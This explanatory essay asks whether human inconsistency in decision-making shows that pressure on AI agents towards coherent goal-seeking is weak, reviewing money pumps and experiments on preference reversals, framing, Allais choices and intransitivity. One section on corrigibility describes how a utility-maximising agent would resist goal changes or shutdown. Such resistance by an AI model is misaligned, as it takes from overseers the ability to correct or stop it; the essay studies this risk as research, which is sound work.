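# Why humans are still incoherent after evolution and markets, and what that says about the pressure on AI agents to become coherent

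## What does coherence mean, and why would anything push an agent towards it?

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, an agent (a person, firm or computer program) is coherent when its preferences and choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Several writers on AI risk expect capable AI agents to come under pressure to be coherent. This worries them because an agent that consistently pursues one goal has reason to stop anyone from changing the goal or switching the agent off. Humans have lived under natural selection for their whole history as a species, and under market competition for a small part of it, yet they still choose inconsistently, which may be evidence that the pressure is weak. How good that evidence is depends on what the pressure is supposed to be.

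### Preferences, gambles and four axioms

Expected utility theory covers choices whose results are uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5, staying dry with free hands is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain fell to 0.4, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 6, and the walker should leave it.

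One can derive the numbers from the agent's preferences between gambles, so they need not measure pleasure or money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. The method works only if the person's preferences are consistent with one another. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made this condition precise by proving that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

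An agent satisfies *completeness* if, for any two options, it either prefers one to the other or finds them equally good. Someone may violate this by having no ranking of, say, two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, which is different from judging them equally good. An agent satisfies *transitivity* if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

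*Independence* is a less obvious axiom. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a person who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, since the gamble might leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. But the second pair of options is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both, so the reversal violates independence. This is a version of the Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, and many people who choose this way see nothing wrong with it.

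The last condition is *continuity*. If an agent ranks three options from worst to best, there must be some gamble between the worst and the best that it finds exactly as good as the middle one. Many people object that they wouldn't risk their lives for ten dollars at any odds. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of death.

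### The money pump

One reason for an agent to satisfy the axioms is that violating them can leave it worse off by its own standards. The following example adds prices to one from the research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, each strongly enough to pay one cent for the swap. It starts with an apple and a dollar. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again, but only 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has spent 99 cents, still holds an apple and would still rather have a quince. A series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent but together a sure loss, is called a money pump.

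Gustafsson grants that an agent can escape this form of the pump by predicting its own later choices. Suppose the agent knows that three offers are coming and that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. Reasoning backwards, it sees that if it bought the pear, it would then pay for the apple and end up with an apple and three cents less than it started with. It prefers a quince to an apple, so it buys the quince and refuses the pear, having paid one cent for something it wanted more.

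Gustafsson's repair is to have the trader ask for the money first. The trader offers to go away for one cent. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a pear for the agent's apple, and if the agent refuses that too, a quince for the apple. The dealing ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The agent would accept the last offer, because it prefers a quince to an apple. It would therefore accept the second, because it prefers a pear to a quince. That makes the first offer a choice between an apple less one cent and a pear, and the agent pays because it prefers the apple even with the cent gone. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers, and it knew the whole arrangement beforehand.

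The agent might still avoid the loss by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that. On one of several accounts Gustafsson considers of how such resolve could work, the agent revises its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants to trade. Gustafsson thinks this concedes that the original preferences were faulty, because the agent had to drop them to keep its money. If an agent drops its cyclic preferences for that reason, the prospect of a loss has also made it more coherent.

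Some philosophers object that no theorem shows an incoherent agent must pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another it could have followed. They argue that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses and that money-pump arguments rest on further assumptions.

### From an argument about losses to a force on agents

A proof that cyclic preferences lose money does not change the agents that have them. The fruit trader could keep paying until the dollar ran out. Something has to connect the loss to a change in the agent, and *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) distinguishes three ways this could happen. The agent may have an incentive to reform itself. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour more coherent versions. Or coherent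 agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Coherence pressure is any force that makes an agent more coherent in one of these ways.

Grace mainly develops the self-reform route, and expects the other two to be similar but hasn't thought them through. In her example, a shopping assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and money, its own preferences give it a reason to stop choosing like this. The user and the assistant's makers have the same reason to change it, and their doing so would be the second route.

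A reason to reform does not guarantee reform. AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to change itself:

- It has to detect the flaw, which may be hard when the flaw is a logical relation among many preferences that it cannot easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The loss has to motivate it to become coherent. It could conclude instead that losing the money was fine, since every swap along the way was good.
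- It has to be able to alter its own preferences.

The fruit trader might not meet all of these conditions. It may never see its three preferences side by side, or it may meet a dishonest fruit seller only once in its life. Similar conditions apply to an outsider with power over the agent, such as its developer. An entity without anything like preferences is under no such pressure. Grace therefore concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence, which for all anyone knows may be too weak to matter in most cases.

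Where the pressure does work, she expects it to make agents more purposeful. A suitably odd set of goals can make any behaviour look coherent, but an agent that becomes more coherent starts from the preferences it already has. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. Becoming coherent is more likely to make it value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to give it a wish to ride a dolphin. It ends up wanting roughly what it wanted before and wasting less in pursuing it, much as a company does better with one chief executive than with three who take turns and undo each other's work.

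That matters for corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by those responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires that such an agent at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, that it not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it repair or report broken safety measures, and that it preserve the programmers' control, including over any new agents it builds. An expected-utility maximiser has the opposite incentives by default. If it maximises some function U and its programmers want to replace U, it has a reason to stop them, because the replacement would lead to less U. This holds even when it understands that they never meant it to have U. It has the same kind of reason to resist shutdown, and a utility bonus for shutting down on command is hard to set correctly. In the paper's model, an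 agent with too small a bonus will spend resources to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one with too large a bonus will spend resources to get it pressed. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that corrigibility is "anti-natural" because the kind of thinking that gets round a technical obstacle also gets round a programmer's constraint, so capable goal-directed reasoning tends to undo it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks training that rewards deference could make corrigibility self-reinforcing, and according to *The Veto Variable* (2026) no result yet decides between the two views. Strong coherence pressure would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since it would tend to turn a loosely organised, deferential agent into something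 closer to a maximiser, while weak pressure would give the deference a better chance of lasting.

### The argument from the human case

Grace argues that the pressure exists, but that it is evidently not so strong that humans "are whipped into coherence in mere hundreds of thousands of years". Her example is the Allais paradox, on which she calls people "insistently incoherent".

Grace's brief remark can be built into a fuller argument. All three routes to coherence were open to humans. People notice conflicts among their own preferences and try to settle them. Natural selection shaped them, and they have always competed with one another for mates, land, jobs and customers. If any of these had pushed people strongly towards coherence, they would by now choose consistently, and they do not. So the push is weak, and AI agents subject to a similar push may also remain incoherent for a long time,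 perhaps long enough for trained deference to survive. Grace stops well short of that last claim.

The pseudonymous author DragonGod goes further in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), asking those who expect AI to become a maximiser of one fixed utility function to explain why no human or other animal has become one. On DragonGod's view, human values are influences on decisions that vary with the context, with no single function behind them. The post is openly speculative. One commenter replied that humans are simply the first species to reach industrial civilisation and might have become coherent after another million or two years of adapting to it, but that building a coherent machine is quicker. Another pointed out that agents can build maximisers without ever reforming themselves. If these replies are right, human incoherence does not rule out strongly coherent AI, though neither commenter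 offered evidence that human brains were becoming more coherent.

Grace cautions in a footnote that the time humans have taken is a poor guide to the time machines will take, because well-designed computers have already done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The strength of the pressure also depends on how hard it is for an agent to become more coherent, which depends on the mechanisms available for doing so. Nobody knows which other forces acted on humans, and some may even have favoured apparent incoherence, since a social animal can benefit from hypocrisy.

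It could be a mistake to infer from human inconsistency that the pressure towards coherence is weak, for four reasons. First, the inconsistency may be only apparent. A person who trades an apple for a quince and later buys the apple back may just like variety, but an observer who records only the names of the fruit will mistakenly see a cycle in their preferences. Second, natural selection may never have favoured coherence, because reproductive success did not depend on satisfying the axioms. Third, selection may have favoured coherence, but each lapse reduced reproductive success too little to matter, or other advantages outweighed the benefits of coherence. Fourth, the human record might be a fair measure of the pressure on humans and still a bad guide to AI, because developers train AI models by different methods and use them under different conditions from those that shaped people.

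## How inconsistent are people's choices when tested?

Psychologists and economists have tested people's choices against the axioms of rational choice for over half a century, and many people violate them. Natural selection and competition can act only on how much these violations harm people, not on how often they occur, so a common inconsistency that does little harm could survive indefinitely even if both forces were strong.

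### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

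Someone with a single ranking of the bets would put the higher price on the one they had chosen. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. This is called a preference reversal. Careless answers should have produced reversals in both directions, but 144 students never chose the riskier bet and then priced the safer one higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

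Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students played for real money, answered every question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the final one. Eleven still reversed their preferences. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, one student chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times. Both bets carried a small loss otherwise. He finally priced the bet he preferred at 400 points and the other at 550. Someone could therefore sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, buy that back for 400, and be ready to start again with a profit of 150 points.

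The experimenters explained the conflict to the eleven students and urged them to resolve it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how the money pump worked. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Most of the students were willing to become more coherent, but only after an experimenter pointed out the problem. This fits AI Impacts' condition that an agent must detect a flaw before it can reform.

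Nobody ran the money pump on these students. The two bets in a pair had nearly equal average payoffs, so a student lost almost nothing on average by choosing either one, and a bad price lost them money only if someone traded on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that such shortcuts might be efficient outside the laboratory, in a world that isn't set up to exploit them. The psychologist Amos Tversky had made a similar point about a 1969 experiment in which he induced people to choose in cycles.

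Gamblers betting their own money also reverse their preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, offered the same kind of bets to customers at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer running the game. Forty-four people, seven of them casino dealers, completed 53 games. When they had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time. The opposite reversal happened 10% of the time. On unfavourable bets, where the theory predicts that people will overreact to the large possible loss, the predicted reversal happened 76% of the time and the opposite one 20%. The stakes were low, however. No player used chips worth more than 25 cents, and players lost an average of $2.36 over a game lasting one to four hours.

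Economists were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid participants real money and varied the procedure to test other explanations, but the reversals persisted and were, if anything, more frequent with payment than without. According to Collins and James (2015), Cox and Grether reduced the reversals in 1996, in one of several experiments where market trading weakened such anomalies.

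### The same outcomes, described differently

Pricing and choosing are different tasks, but people's choices can also change when only the description of the options changes. This is called a framing effect. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain.

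Another 155 students read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die; under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain outcome. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments at 36 sites, gave the problem to over 6,000 people and found the same shift, but about half as large.

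Some psychologists object that people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the descriptions are not equivalent. Even if they are equivalent, the inconsistency causes no extra deaths on average, because an average of 200 people survive under every programme. The effect shows that wording can move people between options that are equally good on that measure, but not whether it would also move them to a much worse one.

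### Allais's gambles

The example of the $3 million gamble in the previous section violated independence by shrinking all the chances in proportion. Allais's best-known choices do it by changing a part that two gambles have in common. In dollars, the first choice is between:

- **A:** $1 million for certain.
- **B:** an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

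The second is between:

- **C:** an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- **D:** a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B means that u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5), which simplifies to 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5). Choosing D over C means that 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1). No utilities satisfy both inequalities, however cautious the person is about money. A and B each contain an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing turns them into C and D, so under independence the replacement should not affect the choice.

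Kahneman and Tversky tried a version with modest sums in 1979. They offered 72 people either 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain sum. When the choice was between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400, 83% took the larger prize. Random error alone is a poor explanation. If most people really preferred the 2,400 option both times, error could shrink that majority towards half but not reverse it.

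But the violation cost people very little. The gamble in the first choice was worth 2,409 pounds on average, so the people who took the certain sum gave up nine pounds, less than half a per cent. In the second choice most people took the option with the higher average. With Allais's millions, the average payoffs of A and B differ by much more, $390,000, but someone for whom the first million matters much more than the next four may be right to give that up. Losses would add up if a person faced such gambles often, but studies that *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* cites find that people choose the option with the higher average payoff more often when they will play it many times.

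### What inconsistency costs at the supermarket

Gambles designed to elicit inconsistent choices are weak evidence about ordinary life. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures, in money terms, how inconsistent households are in their grocery shopping.

Their method relies on changing prices. Suppose that in May a pizza costs $2 and a box of cereal $1, and a household buys four pizzas and two boxes of cereal for $10. In June the prices are swapped, and the household buys two pizzas and four boxes of cereal, again for $10. In May the June basket would have cost only $8, so the household seems to prefer the May basket. But in June the May basket would have cost only $8, and the household bought the other one. If its tastes didn't change, no ranking of the baskets explains both choices.

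A trader could buy the June basket at May prices and the May basket at June prices, for $8 each. Selling each basket to the household for the $10 it was willing to pay would make the trader $4. Dividing this by the $20 the household spent gives a money pump index of 20%. For longer cycles, the index adds up how much more the household spent at each step than the next basket in the cycle would have cost at the same prices, then divides the total by the household's spending over the whole cycle.

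Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 households in a city in the American Midwest. They grouped purchases into 26 four-week periods, which gives 325 pairs of periods to compare. About 80% of the households (395) contradicted themselves at least once. But the median household did so in only two of the 325 pairs, and the median index was about 6%. At the average food bill of $213 a month, that is $12.80.

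The index applies only to the periods in which a contradiction occurs. Two contradictions, each costing 6% of two months' spending, come to roughly $50 out of more than $5,500 spent over the two years, or about 1%. Even that figure assumes a trader who knew every purchase in advance, and Echenique and colleagues call this trader a fictional character.

Some of the contradictions may not be real, because the researchers used shelf prices and shoppers sometimes paid less with coupons. When they allowed for price errors as large as the typical coupon discount, none of the contradictions was big enough to rule out a perfectly consistent shopper. Their test was biased towards that result, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size before the test rejected consistency in even about 5% of cases. The number of contradictions is also a poor guide to how irrational a household is.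 In simulations where households divided their food budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves, far fewer than in the real data.

### Consistency and wealth

Evidence from the Netherlands points to a larger cost of incoherence than the grocery figures, which suggest it is close to zero. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population and gave each of them 25 decisions. In each decision, the person divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. The relative price of points in the two accounts changed from one decision to the next.

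The researchers scored each person by how much all the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The household with the pizzas would score 0.8, because the basket it passed over cost 80% of what it spent. The average score was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. A person's worst contradictions determine this figure, so it is an upper limit on the waste in any single decision, and most decisions may have wasted much less. People with higher incomes or more education scored higher, and older people scored lower.

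They then compared the score of the person who managed each household's finances with the household's wealth. In a sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure. That is about €30,000 at the panel's average household wealth of €164,130. The estimate ranged from 15% to 19% across different versions of the analysis, and controlling for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan made little difference.

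This is a correlation, so inconsistency may not be what made people poorer. Whatever helps someone answer 25 abstract budget questions consistently may also help them choose a mortgage. People with higher consistency scores were more likely to own a home, which the Dutch tax system strongly favoured, so part of the wealth gap may come from one good decision rather than from avoiding thousands of small losses. Controlling for scores on a short reasoning test weakened the link between consistency and wealth somewhat but did not remove it.

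Later work casts doubt on whether the score measures a general trait. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two scores for 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, one from a similar task and one from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were nearly the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people who were consistent in one were no more likely to be consistent in the other.

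Chen and colleagues also tested whether each person's choices were more consistent than a random reshuffling of their spending shares between budgets. By this test, 77% of people were approximately maximising something in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket, even though the averages were similar. Noisy data on two kinds of food could hide an underlying trait, but if general coherence made people richer, one would expect some sign of it in their shopping.

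### Mistakes or preferences?

Whether people would become more consistent if they were more capable depends partly on why they are inconsistent. More ability or time should reduce axiom violations that happen because a problem is hard to work out, but more ability may not change choices that people are still happy with once they understand them.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared how people value gambles with how they value riskless copies of them. In a typical gamble, the subject received the contents of one box chosen at random from 100, of which 90 held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the riskless copy, the subject received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

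People made the same errors with real gambles and with riskless copies of them. They undervalued large chances of winning and overvalued small ones, and did the opposite for losses. This pattern was about 97% as strong in the riskless copies. People also seemed to give losses extra weight even when no loss was possible, and this effect was about 80% as strong as with real gambles. Those who misjudged the riskless copies most also tended to value the gambles furthest from their average payoff. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk is a response to complexity.

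Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, argued instead that the experiment had confused its subjects. Three-quarters of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The quarter who made none mostly valued the riskless copies correctly, but still showed the usual pattern with the gambles. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train subjects, and that those who made no errors on them still misvalued the riskless copies on average, although the median person valued them correctly.

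A larger study, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), has since supported the critics on the Allais pattern. The researchers ran experiments with more than 4,000 people, checked whether each person understood each task, and gave some of them prominent reminders that the riskless tasks involved no risk. The version of the Allais pattern in which all the chances shrink in proportion was robust with real gambles. In the riskless copies it became much weaker once the researchers accounted for confusion, and they traced what remained to causes that do not imply a mistake in the risky choices.

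Preference reversals and the Allais pattern, the two best-known kinds of inconsistency, may respond differently to greater ability. Nine of the eleven students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed gave up at least one reversal after someone explained it to them. The Allais pattern appears in people who understand the task, and better arithmetic alone would probably leave much of it in place.

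## Are intransitive choices real incoherence or consistent preferences over richer outcomes?

Cyclic preferences would be strong evidence of human incoherence, since a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is open to a money pump. But an observer can mistake consistent choices for a cycle. The person may have changed their mind between choices, or may care about something the observer left out of the description. Psychologists have mostly debated the first possibility, and philosophers the second.

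### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Prize | Chance of winning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc. The discs of neighbouring gambles looked almost alike. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbours and take the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference in chance between the top and bottom of the list and take the likelier win. These people would prefer the $5.00 gamble to the $4.75 one, the $4.75 gamble to the $4.50 one and so on down the list, but prefer the $4.00 gamble to the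 $5.00 one.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices already leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. The majority choices of six students formed a cycle. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, yet took the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time. Another described doing exactly what Tversky had predicted, and when asked whether it might lead to a cycle, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

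Tversky selected the students, so six in eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are. He also gave the gambles to 36 students he had not screened, and 13 of them met the standard he had used for selection. When he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, only six did.

Tversky thought the same thing happened outside the laboratory. He imagined a buyer who wants the simplest version of a car, at $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, then a good radio, then power brakes, and each addition seems negligible next to the price of the car. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and realises that they would rather have the simple one than spend $504 on extras. Tversky argued that people seldom discover such cycles because they usually choose in sequence and never compare the last option with one they rejected earlier.

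### Cycles from people who never have one

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, used an example to show that this method can find a cycle in the choices of someone whose preferences are always transitive. A doctoral student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time. She always chooses whichever is nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, and the cycle appears only when someone combines her choices across days.

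There is a limit to what shifting rankings can produce. Suppose a person picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. At most 10% of their rankings put B above A, and at most 10% put C above B. In all the others, at least 80%, A is above B and B is above C, so A must be above C. If the person picks A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain it. In general, writing P for how often the person makes each choice:

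P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The Harvard student who took the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time also took $5.00 over $4.25 in 45% of choices, and $4.25 over $4.00 in 85%. If these choices came from a mixture of transitive rankings, the student would take $5.00 over $4.00 at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20. The student did so three times, which breaks the limit, but a gap of three choices could easily be luck. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of each student's choices together and found that only one of Tversky's eight students broke the limits by more than chance would explain.

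They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They raised the prizes to match inflation and added two sets of gambles, one with equal average payoffs and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student broke the limits significantly, in both sets of cash gambles. Nobody did so in the set with non-cash prizes.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that this test can miss real cycles. Someone could choose in a cycle every time, going one way round on two-thirds of occasions and the opposite way on the rest, and still pass, because their overall proportions would be practically the same as the adviser's. The test also treats repeated choices as independent, but when Birnbaum reanalysed the 18 students' data, he found that for 15 of them, choices made closer together were more alike.

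Birnbaum prefers to ask each question twice within the same block of trials and use the contradictions to estimate how often people make mistakes. If someone answers the same question differently 18% of the time, each answer has about a 10% chance of being a mistake, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Cycles count as real only if they are too frequent for mistakes alone to explain. This method also found few real cycles. In a 2007 study that offered prizes 100 times larger than Tversky's, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1% of people were truly intransitive. A later study of 220 people, which Birnbaum (2023) reported in *Dominance and transitivity*, found a violation rate of about 3%.

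Ranyard and Taylor read the evidence differently. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, they describe a model that fits most individuals' choices in six replications of Tversky's task, and many of those individuals showed predictable majority cycles. But the adviser also produces majority cycles, without ever having an intransitive preference.

The best evidence for real cycles comes from how long people take to choose. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, start from two well-established regularities. People choose faster when they have a strong preference, and they make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, so mistakes tend to be slow. The paper proves that if, for every deadline, a person has picked A more often than B among the choices made before it, then the person prefers A on balance. This holds whatever form the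 random error takes, and even if the person's ranking shifts from moment to moment. If the same test shows that the person also prefers B to C and C to A, the cycle is real.

They applied this to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. The test could not settle every preference in many of the possible cycles. Among those where it could, an average of 19% of a person's cycles were intransitive in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one. In the most frequent kind, people accepted a series of small trade-offs between prize and probability, then reversed them all in one large trade. Tversky's cycles had the same form, but the example Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give runs in the opposite direction. People repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. The argument depends on speed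 reflecting strength of preference, so it would be weaker if people answered some questions quickly just because the prizes were easier to compare than the probabilities.

These percentages are not comparable to Birnbaum's much lower ones. Birnbaum estimated how often people hold a cyclic pattern among three gambles, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also counted longer loops, which gives more chances to find a cycle. Together, the studies suggest that real cycles exist but appear mainly among options that differ by small steps on two scales.

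### The smaller slice of cake

Even someone who reliably chooses in a cycle may have consistent preferences. Suppose a host lets a diner choose between two slices of cake and gives the other to another guest. The slices weigh 100, 120 or 140 grams. The diner wants as much cake as possible but hates to look greedy, and a difference of 20 grams is too small for anyone to notice. So the diner takes 120 grams over 100, and 140 over 120. But between 140 and 100, the diner takes 100 to avoid looking greedy.

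An observer who records only the weights will see a cycle. But suppose the diner values each outcome at its weight in grams, minus 50 if the choice looks greedy. The first choice is then between 120 and 100, the second between 140 and 120, and the third between 90 and 100, and the diner picks the higher number every time. The observer counted the large slice as one outcome, but for the diner, taking it instead of a medium slice and taking it instead of a small one are different outcomes.

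Redescribing outcomes this way can make anyone's choices transitive. If "an apple when a pear was on offer" is a different outcome from "an apple when a quince was on offer", the fruit trader who lost 99 cents never had cyclic preferences either. Nobody could violate transitivity, so the axiom would rule nothing out.

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The diner's outcomes count as different under this rule, since it is reasonable to mind being rude. The fruit trader's do not, because having turned down a pear does not make an apple any worse. But under this rule one can no longer check a person's coherence by logic alone, because someone has to judge which differences are worth caring about, and people will disagree about that.

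A bolder reply is to admit the cycle and deny that it is a fault. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, because the value of a difference between options need not be proportional to its size. Suppose a person compares options on three or more attributes by weighing the difference on each and adding up the results. Tversky had already proved that this person is sure to avoid cycles only if they weigh every difference in proportion to its size. Anyone who compares options this way and treats small differences as negligible will therefore have a cycle somewhere. Whether or not that is irrational, the car buyer has still lost $504.

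### What a choice of words gives away

People may also choose inconsistently because different sets of options give them different information, as the psychologists Johannes Müller-Trede, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2015. For example, a shopper might be comparing air purifiers rated in an unfamiliar unit. A rating of 240 looks much better than 200 if those are the only two in sight, but hardly better when a third is rated 900. The shopper estimates what the numbers mean from the purifiers on the shelf, and estimates from three different pairs can easily produce a cycle of choices. The shopper would stop cycling after learning what the unit meant, even though what they wanted hadn't changed.

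Sher and McKenzie had made a similar argument about framing effects in 2006. A speaker is more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago, so a listener can learn something about the glass's history from the wording. People who hear that a programme will save 200 of 600 patients may reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of it, and those who hear that 400 will die may infer the opposite. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but the speaker's choice between them is still evidence. This argument does not justify people changing their choice because of the wording when they know that a computer picked it at random.

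### Does every agent maximise something?

Without a limit such as Broome's, redescribing outcomes can make any behaviour coherent. The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah therefore argued, in discussing AI risk, that knowing an agent maximises expected utility does not imply that it will gather resources or do anything else that looks purposeful. Even a creature that lies on the ground twitching is a perfect expected-utility maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to whichever twitch it in fact makes in each situation and 0 to everything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. Ending up back where one started with less money does not prove a mistake either, since a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back has not fallen for a money pump.

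Grace accepts that no behaviour is logically ruled out for a coherent agent, but thinks the conclusion does not follow, because pressure towards coherence could still make some behaviour much more likely. She also argues that coherence depends on what goes on inside an agent as well as on what it does. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a utility function that fits the twitching creature's movements is irrelevant if the creature has other preferences that the twitching frustrates. If the creature can notice this conflict and change itself, it has reason to do so.

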